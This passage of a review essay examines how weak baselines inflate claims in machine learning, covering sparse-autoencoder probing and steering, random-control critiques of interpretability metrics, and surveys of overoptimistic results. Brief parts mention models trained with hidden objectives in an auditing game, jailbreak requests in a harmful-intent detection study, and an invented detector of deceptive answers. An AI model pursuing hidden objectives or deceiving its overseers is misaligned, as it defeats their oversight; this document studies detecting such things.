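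The SAE probes and the baselines both used the activations of Gemma-2-9B on the last token of each text. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and an MLP, with ten settings each.

For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with only the baselines to choose from and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures how much a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

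They then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. For example, one latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

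An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the baselines still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. In a post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

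Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and SAEs might have done relatively better at another layer. But they also chose which SAEs to include by average test score, a mild form of leakage that favours the SAEs. Neither choice obviously explains why the SAEs brought no gain across so many datasets and conditions.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*Steering* means changing a model's output by changing its activations. The simplest method adds a multiple of a direction w to every activation, so that x becomes x + αw. With an SAE, w is the decoder direction of one latent. If that latent stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model should start to mention the bridge.

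In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering at two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of SAE latents and generated 144 labelled training examples per concept. They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, a language model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any one makes the overall score 0.

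| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, their own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

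Much of the SAE's poor detection score comes from bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, still slightly below the linear probe and about the same as a classifier that only counts words. Choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

The linear probe was worse than the SAE at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily produce it. Another baseline, at least as simple as the probe, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It beat the SAE at both detection and steering.

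Later work has improved the steering results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected latents with a score based on the model's confidence in its tokens, which raised average steering scores on all three models shown. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic descriptions with users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each latent to the tag it predicted best, filtered out latents with little effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Their SAEs came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but scored below prompting.

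This is good evidence that *AxBench* understated what SAEs can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, so they tested SAEs on concepts that have a good latent, whereas the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' own list of concepts. Someone who needs to steer a particular concept can't choose it based on what the SAE has learned.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

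In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful latents to handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than a linear probe, which can use any pattern in the activations.

The training set had 4,046 examples, and the test set had 3,850 from other datasets. Some of the harmful requests contained jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. The data also included harmless requests made to look harmful, such as training examples that asked only how many words a harmful text contained.

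| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks |
| One latent | failed to fit even the training data |
| About 20 latents | good on familiar kinds of request, distinctly worse on new ones |

Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ also did worse on new requests than one on the original activation x, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

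SAEs did help clean the data. One latent that separated the classes well seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed clues like this before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. A comparison on the uncleaned data might have been more favourable to SAEs.

After this project, the team decided to put less effort into basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues say their own results alone would not have been enough to justify that decision. They also considered negative results from other groups, known flaws in SAEs and the small number of convincing successes. They still expect SAEs to be useful in some situations, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour, but no longer expect them to transform the field.

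### Untrained transformers

Researchers often judge SAEs by how well people or language models can describe their latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this measure by training SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and of randomized copies that had learned nothing. They made the copies by replacing the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix.

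Scoring a latent takes two steps. A language model writes a description of the latent, and then a language model uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate it. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random models overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a further control, which used new random numbers as the input for every occurrence of a token. On the smallest models, trained models scored higher than random ones.

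An SAE may find describable latents in a random network because the network's input already has sparse structure. Suppose the input is a sparse mixture of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, and also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser.

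However, latents in random models usually responded to only one token or a few, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as latents for abstract concepts should. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the usual scores don't capture this difference, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

### Known features and frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first made artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features and combined about 20 of them in each example. Some features were far more common than others. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

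All four SAE designs captured about 71% of the variance in the data. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. An SAE can reconstruct much of this data without learning the rarer features because the most common 9% account for about 59% of all feature activity. Rarity doesn't fully explain the missed features, since BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 when all were equally common, while TopK found 99.9%.

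Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, together with three random controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start random and can change only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random, so training can adjust only the threshold at which each latent becomes active and what the decoder does with it.

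The table shows averages over three seeds for the BatchTopK design with 73,728 latents. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for each concept. In the editing test, the experimenters replace some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
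|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's summary, the controls score 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the trained SAE. The controls' interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, but their probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single control did that well on all three. With three seeds per version, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across all models and layers tested.

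The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only about 0.05 better than no edit, compared with about 0.22 for the trained SAE's 0.72. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely better than no edit, so it means little that the controls came close there.

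The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest control but also the least random. Its encoder trains freely, and its directions can move further than a similarity of 0.8 suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The control could therefore have learned a lot about real features. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the feature, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. Both are still fairly high, so the concern about the metrics remains.

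### What the random controls test

A random control tests the interpretability metric itself. If an SAE trained on a model with random weights gets a high score, a high score on a trained model is weak evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. The latents from the trained model may still be meaningful.

The sheaf experiments with shuffled maps measured accuracy on the task itself, but interpretability and probing scores are only proxies for what researchers want to know, which is whether the latents match the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs.

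Heap and colleagues randomise the language model, which tests whether a score depends on what that model learned. Korznikov and colleagues randomise parts of the SAE, which tests whether the score depends on the directions or activity patterns the SAE learned. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, and the probing test uses only the best match.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and concluded that two of its metrics should not be used at all. The others vary more between repeated runs, and separate good SAEs from bad ones less well, than the field had assumed. Chanin also cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained with different seeds share only about 30% of their features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each SAE finds the model's one true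 set of concepts.

Newer designs have not clearly solved these problems. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues had singled out Matryoshka SAEs as promising. But on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark with more realistic artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka recovered features worst of the four designs they tested, and TopK best. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its random controls again came close to the trained version.

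### Finding what nobody has labelled

The best defence of SAEs is that most of these comparisons test classification, while SAEs are meant to find useful concepts before anyone has chosen which concepts to look for. A linear probe is trained directly on the labels, whereas an SAE is trained without them and loses some information when it compresses the activations. It would therefore be surprising if SAEs beat probes at classification when good labels are available.

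In the discussion of the DeepMind results, interpretability researcher Sam Marks said he expects that even a perfect SAE might not give classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts for a task people care about.

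Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by switching off those that shouldn't affect a decision. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to choose which latents to keep. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three datasets. These gains were much smaller than the loss from moving to unfamiliar texts.

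Marks and his colleagues had earlier used this approach on a classifier of biographies that relied on gender. They found the latents related to gender and removed their influence without any examples labelled by gender, which a linear probe would need. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks says this makes the result less impressive, but he still thinks interpretability could help where no labelled data can isolate the problem.

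In an auditing game, researchers examine a model to uncover a hidden objective that others have trained into it. Methods based on SAEs did well in one that Marks worked on, but semantic search, which looks for training texts with related meanings, also worked well. SAEs helped the audit, but it doesn't show that they were necessary.

SAE latents can also reveal errors in evaluation datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labels as correct. A vote by three language models on 1,000 sentences disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. Where the vote and label differed, the single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did. But logistic regression had also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences, so an SAE wasn't needed to notice the problem.

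Kantamneni and Engels still found SAEs much easier to use for this kind of work, because public websites already provide descriptions and examples for the latents. They also think their simpler method could miss a misleading pattern that is only the second or third strongest in the data. They suggest a benchmark in which people have to do a lot of interpretability work in a short time, where SAEs might do better. A fair version would give the comparison group good tools too, including linear probes and semantic search.

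## What the cases share and how common weak baselines are

Sparse autoencoders are the last of the nine cases. The table compares all nine, with separate rows for Hamiltonian and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which together count as one case.

| Structure | What researchers credited it with | Fault or confound | What did the work instead | Where the structure still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic space | better predictions on tree-like graphs | two lines of code crippled the MLP baseline | node features, or ordinary message passing | few dimensions, with answers computed from distances in a tree |
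| Networks for heterophily | accuracy when linked nodes differ | copies of test nodes in the training data | memorised lists of links | keeping a node's own features separate |
| Learned sheaf maps | keeping classes apart in deep networks | small, faulty benchmarks and frozen ablations | probably residual connections and better settings | the Roman-Empire graph, and tasks that require aligning features before averaging |
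| Hamiltonian networks | accurate long predictions through conserved energy | several biases in one design | second-order dynamics, on many systems | pendulums described by angles, long molecular simulations |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold networks | accuracy derived from a theorem | unequal computation, and curves bundled with their layout | flexible curves, which also work in an MLP | fast versions with lookup tables |
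| HiPPO matrix | memory of distant inputs | comparison only with random starting values, and no pretraining | a good spread of frequencies, pretraining, short convolutions | Path-X without pretraining |
| HRM's two modules | brain-like planning | no separate test of the modules and the loop around them | repeated refinement, with training after every pass | a slowly changing state, which needs no module of its own |
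| Quantum entanglement | better classification | often no control without entanglement | classical layers, and kernels close to a Gaussian | quantum data, possibly savings in memory |
| Rotation symmetry | lower error, faster gains with scale | comparisons that changed more than the symmetry or ignored running time | rotated training copies, in large plain networks | lower error for the same number of operations |
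| Sparse autoencoders | finding the concepts a model uses | scores that partly random versions nearly match | linear probes and differences between class averages | looking for concepts nobody has labelled |

### Five kinds of fault

Most of the cases involve more than one of these faults:

- Broken baseline: an error or a needless restriction holds the simple model back, as in the hyperbolic comparisons.
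- Leaked data: test answers reach the model, as they did through the duplicated Wikipedia pages.
- Unequal tuning or compute: one side gets more settings, operations or running time, as HRM did against a single transformer.
- Bundled ingredients: a new design changes several things at once and the credit goes to the most mathematical of them.
- Uninformative metric: a model without the property in question also gets a good score, as when latents from random transformers were as easy to describe as latents from trained ones.

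Bundling appears in at least six of the nine cases. It is also the easiest fault to miss, because every number in the original paper can be correct even when the paper's explanation for them is wrong.

The cases differ most in how much of the mathematical structure remains useful after comparison with simple baselines. In Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, Hamiltonian networks and HRM, one ingredient of each design worked without most of the rest. HiPPO and rotation symmetry supply something a network can also learn, so their value depends on how much data and compute are available. Hyperbolic space and sheaves help on tasks that closely match their assumptions.

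The evidence also varies in strength. Anyone can check the two lines of code and the duplicated pages, but the dispute about rotation symmetry is still open.

### Checking every paper on one topic

These cases became known because someone found a problem, so they can't show how common such problems are. Measuring that requires checking every paper on a topic, including the ones nobody suspects. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) attempted this for machine learning methods for solving the equations of fluid flow and related physics.

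A standard solver for these equations divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers typically run such a solver to produce training data, train a network to imitate it, and report how much faster the network is. McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison:

1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
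2. Compare with a numerical method that is efficient for that equation.

Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds to reach an error of 0.1%, and a network takes 1 second but has an error of 2%. The network looks 100 times as fast. But if the same solver reaches 2% in half a second on a coarser grid, the network is half as fast at that accuracy. Without the first rule, a solver on a coarse grid could count as orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid.

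To find the papers, McGreivy and Hakim listed researchers in the field and read the titles of everything those researchers had published since 2016. They then checked every paper that cited either of two key works. This produced 358 candidates, of which 82 met their criteria when the search ended in April 2023. They left out physics-informed neural networks, a popular method known to be slower than standard solvers at this job.

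Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat a standard solver. Sixty of those 76 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 followed both, and two were doubtful. Only one of the 17 most cited papers made a fair comparison. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim judged for themselves which methods are efficient, but when they were unsure whether a paper followed a rule, they counted it as following the rule, so 79% is probably not an overestimate.

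They also repeated results from ten papers with a stronger baseline. Five of them show the range:

| Problem | Published result for the network | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions, another paper | 40 to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| A quantity carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
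| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of a fluid | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, used to find pressure | up to 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the old one, and in seven it beat the network. The other three networks still beat the new baseline, but by a smaller margin, so a weak baseline doesn't prove that a claim is false. Seven out of ten also isn't an estimate of the failure rate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems.

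### Selective reporting

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for results that researchers had left out. In a random sample of papers on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. Some papers in the main review gave running times for some equations but not others, and three compared the network with a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the body.

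Their most striking evidence comes from comparing the 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage with 60 randomly chosen papers on physics-informed networks, whose authors presumably knew that their method was slower. The abstract included a speed comparison with standard solvers in 80% of the first group and 8% of the second.

That gap is not very informative, because papers had to compare speed somewhere to enter the first group but not the second. Only seven of the 60 physics-informed papers compared speed, and five of those seven (71%) did so in the abstract, which is close to the first group's 80%. The better evidence of biased reporting is that the other 53 never mentioned how fast their method was compared with standard solvers. Some researchers may have left this out because the answer was well known or because speed wasn't their aim. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased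 reporting but not proof.

In his thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics*, McGreivy (2024) developed ways to make learned solvers respect physical conservation laws, and concluded that the approach was less promising than he had first believed.

### Nineteen multimodal models

The fluid-flow review compares networks with conventional algorithms. *Fusion or Confusion?* (Rheude, Eils and Wild, 2025) is closer to the nine cases because it tests whether elaborate networks beat simple ones. It covers multimodal learning, which combines several kinds of data, such as a patient's X-ray, heart trace and blood tests.

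They rebuilt 19 published methods and ran them on nine datasets with between 2 and 23 kinds of data. Their simple model has one encoder for each kind of data and a transformer that processes all the encoders' outputs together. Every method used the same encoders and data splits and was tuned separately. They then estimated the probability that a method is more than 1% better than the simple model, more than 1% worse, or within 1% of it. The table gives some of the results.

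| Method | Better by over 1% | Within 1% | Worse by over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Mamba | 30% | 67% | 3% |
| MMPareto | 19% | 67% | 13% |
| MulT | 26% | 41% | 33% |
| DGL | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Best single kind of data | 41% | 6% | 53% |

No multimodal method had more than about a 30% chance of a meaningful advantage. The chance was higher when using only one kind of data, although choosing the best-performing kind biases that estimate upward. C-Mamba may have a small real advantage, but on one medical dataset it took 253 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 14.6 for the simple model, and raised the AUROC only from 0.6545 to 0.6603.

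Rheude and colleagues also found that none of the original papers reported tuning the settings or testing for statistical significance, and only 21% gave error bars. They looked more closely at one method, AUG, whose paper had been chosen for an oral presentation at a leading conference. Its published test on recordings of actors expressing emotions had no validation set, so the test set was also used to choose the model, and the same actors appeared in the training and test data. When Rheude and colleagues put different actors in the training and test data and tuned the methods, the simple model matched or beat AUG.

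The comparison may still favour the simple model, because Rheude and colleagues tuned its basic settings first and used them as the starting point for the other methods. Fully tuning one of those methods separately made no material difference. They did not match the models' parameter counts. The result also doesn't cover systems pretrained on large collections of images and text.

### Graph networks again

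Luo, Shi and Wu had already found that tuned standard graph networks match graph transformers at classifying nodes. In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks* (2025), they extended this result, mostly to predictions about whole graphs, such as the properties of a molecule. They gave three classic networks six common components: edge features, normalisation, dropout, residual connections, feed-forward layers and an encoding of each node's position. At least one of the three networks ranked in the top three on each of 14 datasets, and one ranked first on eight of the datasets.

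This shows how much ordinary components can help, but the comparison isn't fair. On at least five of the datasets, Luo and colleagues copied the competing models' scores from the original papers, while they tuned each of the six components for their own networks. The elaborate models might also improve with similar tuning.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) provides the broadest count for graph networks, using language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5% of such cases, the better score would have closed at least half the gap to the best known result on that dataset.

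The 67.1% probably overstates how common unfair comparisons are. A paper with 20 baselines has many chances to include one low score, and Ritzert did not correct for this. When many papers have tested a method, its best published score is also partly luck, and the automatic extraction sometimes mixes results from incompatible set-ups. Even so, the figures suggest that outdated baselines are common in the field that produced three of the nine cases. Bad data is also still common in that field. Of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five major groups of benchmarks, 42.4% used the old heterophily graphs.

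### Novelty, effort and copied numbers

McGreivy and Hakim attribute weak baselines to a mixture of good intentions and bad incentives. Researchers want to find out where machine learning is useful, so they are less interested in reporting where it isn't. Conferences and journals reward new ideas and positive results, and careers in the field depend partly on the belief that the methods work. Searching thoroughly for a better baseline takes time and can only make the new method look worse.

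Much of the bias can arise unintentionally. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers look for a bug when their own method gets a bad result, but tend to accept a bad result from a competing method. This fits the hyperbolic case well, where successive papers repeated a suspiciously low MLP score.

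Researchers also know their own method and data best. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of methods for analysing biological data and tested each method with the study design from its rival's paper. Three of the four did worse than in their own papers, mainly because the datasets were different. Nießl and colleagues think that differences in expertise and field of application, as well as bias, may explain part of this. Four methods are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the team tested no more because most of the papers they considered did not come with working code that reproduced the results.

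Copying baseline scores from earlier papers saves time but also repeats their flaws. The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations, came with example scores that its creators described as illustrations made with little compute and little or no tuning. Later papers treated them as serious baselines. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) tried tens of settings per dataset for one of the example networks, keeping the original limit of 12 hours per run. They beat the published scores for both that network and a closely related one on 15 of 17 tasks. On four tasks, the error fell by more than a factor of ten.

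Pincha and colleagues gave their network only the latest state of each simulation, while the original baselines could use up to four, so its higher accuracy did not come from extra information. They ran each chosen setting with one seed, so the smaller gains are uncertain, but variation between seeds can't explain the large ones. On some of these tasks, a new architecture could have beaten the published scores by a factor of five and still been worse than the old architecture with better settings.

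Even the reported size of a model can be unreliable, which can make comparisons at equal parameter counts misleading. Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026), in *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*, counted the parameters in the official code of 16 forecasting models and found figures that differed from the published ones by up to a factor of 289. In a milder example, one paper reported 840 parameters for a model that has 1,680 in its code, because the paper counted each complex number as one parameter instead of two.

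Researchers get little reward for correcting such errors. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning conferences have no robust way to correct published mistakes, and propose a separate track for refutations and critiques.

In at least four of the nine cases (hyperbolic space, sheaf maps, quantum models and sparse autoencoders), researchers who had worked on the structure helped show its limits. This is some evidence that bad faith is not the main cause of weak baselines. It may also mean that outsiders rarely know a field well enough to find them.

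### How striking failures distort the picture

The nine cases were selected twice, first because someone suspected a problem and then because the result was interesting enough to be published and noticed. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 elaborate designs, 200 of which add nothing, and others re-examine 60 of the useless designs (30%) and 40 of the useful ones (5%). If 90% of the refutations and 30% of the confirmations are published, readers will see 54 refutations and 12 confirmations, a failure rate of 82% when the true rate is 20%.

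People who refute a method can also have something to promote. Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly (2026) report in *Can AI be Easy?* that simple methods match or beat more elaborate ones on many software-engineering tasks, but they also present their own toolkit of simple methods. They do restrict the claim to tabular data in which each outcome is expensive to measure.

McGreivy and Hakim's review of fluid solvers avoids part of this problem because it covered every paper they could find, whether or not the result looked suspicious. But they chose a field they knew, where comparisons are unusually difficult. They found that 79% of favourable claims in that field up to early 2023 rested on weak comparisons, which doesn't mean that 79% of the methods fail.

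Buchka and colleagues come closer to measuring how much of a claimed advantage remains when other people test the method. They collected pairs of methods for processing one kind of genetic data and compared the results in the paper that introduced the newer method with those in later papers by other people. The newer method won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the introducing papers and 64.3% of the comparisons in later papers. New methods were therefore better on average, but much less reliably than their inventors reported. The study is small, was not based on a systematic literature search, and recorded only which method won, not by how much.

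Existing random samples of machine-learning papers don't measure how common weak baselines are. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 papers at random from the conference and used a language model to compare each paper with its code. The system reported 609 discrepancies among the 87 papers with code, and it found the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% to be wrong.

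An older replication effort by Raff, which Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) cite in *RECLAIM*, reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code. Neither figure measures how often elaborate designs fail, because a result can reproduce exactly even if the structure credited for it contributes nothing. To estimate how often they fail, researchers would have to randomly sample papers that propose such designs and retrain every model without its elaborate structure, including the models nobody doubts.

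## How safety researchers can test whether a structure does real work

A safety researcher usually needs to know whether one particular design can be relied on, rather than how often elaborate designs fail. The eight steps in the table below should settle most such cases. Steps that require less effort mostly come early, because any step may end the investigation.

The table applies the steps to an invented example. A team builds a detector that uses a language model's activations to classify whether an answer is deceptive. The team arranges the types of deception in a tree, and the detector places a reference point for each type in hyperbolic space, with related types close together. It classifies a new answer by how far the answer is from each of those points. The detector classifies 91% of test answers correctly, compared with 86% for a linear probe, and the team credits the curved space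 for the improvement.

| Step | Curved detector | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and what would refute it | 91.0 | 86.0 (linear probe) | 5.0 |
| 2. Build the strongest simple rival | 91.0 | 88.0 (probe that reads every token) | 3.0 |
| 3. Check the data for leakage | 87.5 | 85.5 (same probe) | 2.0 |
| 4. Match tuning, parameters and compute | 87.5 | 86.3 (tuned MLP of equal size) | 1.2 |
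| 5. Retrain with a trivial and a random structure | 87.5 | 87.0 (flat space), 87.4 (shuffled tree) | 0.5, 0.1 |
| 6. Move the ingredient into a plain model | 87.5 | 87.0 (MLP with rescaled inputs) | 0.5 |
| 7. Run several seeds, with a margin set in advance | 87.4 | 87.0 (flat space) | 0.4 |
| 8. Repeat at several scales | 88.9, 90.2 | 88.6, 89.8 (flat space) | 0.3, 0.4 |

### From the published gap to a fair one

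The team has to write down what they claim will improve, by how much, and which result would count against the claim. Otherwise they can explain away almost any result, perhaps by saying they designed the detector for harder cases. Here they claim that curved space adds at least 1 point over the same detector in flat space, since a smaller gain wouldn't justify the extra computation. If the whole 95% interval for the gain falls below 1 point, they will reject the claim.

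Someone who wants the simple baseline to win should build it. If it matches the elaborate model, the task doesn't need the structure, and the team can stop. If it does worse, the team still has to explain the gap. In the example, the original probe used only the last token of each answer, while the curved detector used every token. A probe on the average of all the tokens scores 88. A classifier that only counts words scores 84, which is suspiciously high for a task that supposedly requires looking inside the model.

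The word counter does well because the test set contains reworded copies of training scenarios. The team moves all versions of each scenario to the same side of the split, and the word counter's score drops to 63. The curved detector loses more than the probe does, so part of its lead came from memorising scenarios. Any remaining gap could still come from leaks the team didn't think to look for. The team fixes leakage before tuning because tuning on leaky data favours settings that exploit the leak, and they would have to retune after fixing it.

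The team had tried 60 settings for the curved detector and one for the probe. An MLP with the same number of weights, the same training time and 60 settings reaches 86.3, which is 1.2 points below the curved detector. Something in the design beyond size and tuning therefore seems to help, though it may not be the mathematics. *Navigating LLM Valley* recommends reporting the values tried, the number of trials for each method and the rule for choosing the winner. Wen and colleagues add that comparisons partway through training can mislead, because rankings often change before the end.

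### Isolating the curvature

The team now retrains the detector with the structure replaced, because altering the trained detector would show only what it relies on. The trivial version has zero curvature, and the random version shuffles the types of deception among the branches of the tree. The detector scores half a point lower with flat space and only slightly lower with the shuffled tree, so the particular tree doesn't matter and the curvature matters little. Liu scores a structure by its smallest advantage over any control, so adding a control can lower the score but never raise it. The curved tree therefore scores 0.1 points.

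The flat detector still beats the MLP by 0.7 points, so another part of the design must be helping. The detector rescales each activation vector to a standard length before placing it in curved space. When the team adds this rescaling to the MLP, the MLP matches the flat detector, so rescaling is enough to produce the 0.7-point gain. If the MLP had not improved, the team couldn't have concluded that rescaling was useless, because it might help only in combination with another part.

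These results could still be luck, so the team trains the curved and flat detectors ten times, each time with a new seed and a separate set of scenarios. The average gain is 0.4 points and the standard deviation of the ten gains is 0.5, which gives a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.76. The gain is probably real, because the interval excludes zero, but it is too small to matter by the team's own standard, because the whole interval is below 1 point.

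Finally, the team repeats the comparison on two larger language models, since a small advantage can grow with scale. It doesn't grow here.

The team can conclude that curved space adds less than a point on scenarios like these, for language models of the sizes tested, but not that it can never help to detect deception. They should probably use the MLP with rescaled inputs. Of the original 5 points, 2 came from the weak probe, 1 from the repeated scenarios, 0.8 from tuning and size, and 0.7 from rescaling. This breakdown is rough because it depends on the order of the steps.

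### A real case: weight decay for Muon

In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) followed much of this procedure to test a change to the Muon optimizer. The change lowers the weight decay coefficient as the learning rate falls, instead of keeping it constant. Xin measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits a language model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

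When both versions used the same settings, the new schedule did better by 0.035 bits per byte, equivalent to using about 1.5 times as much compute. When Xin tuned each version separately, the gap fell to 0.0026, equivalent to only 1.03 times as much. Xin had decided in advance that 0.002 was the smallest gap that would matter in practice. The new schedule did better in all four pairs of seeds, but the 95% interval ran from 0.0018 to 0.0034, so it included values below that threshold. Xin describes the gain as consistent but not large.

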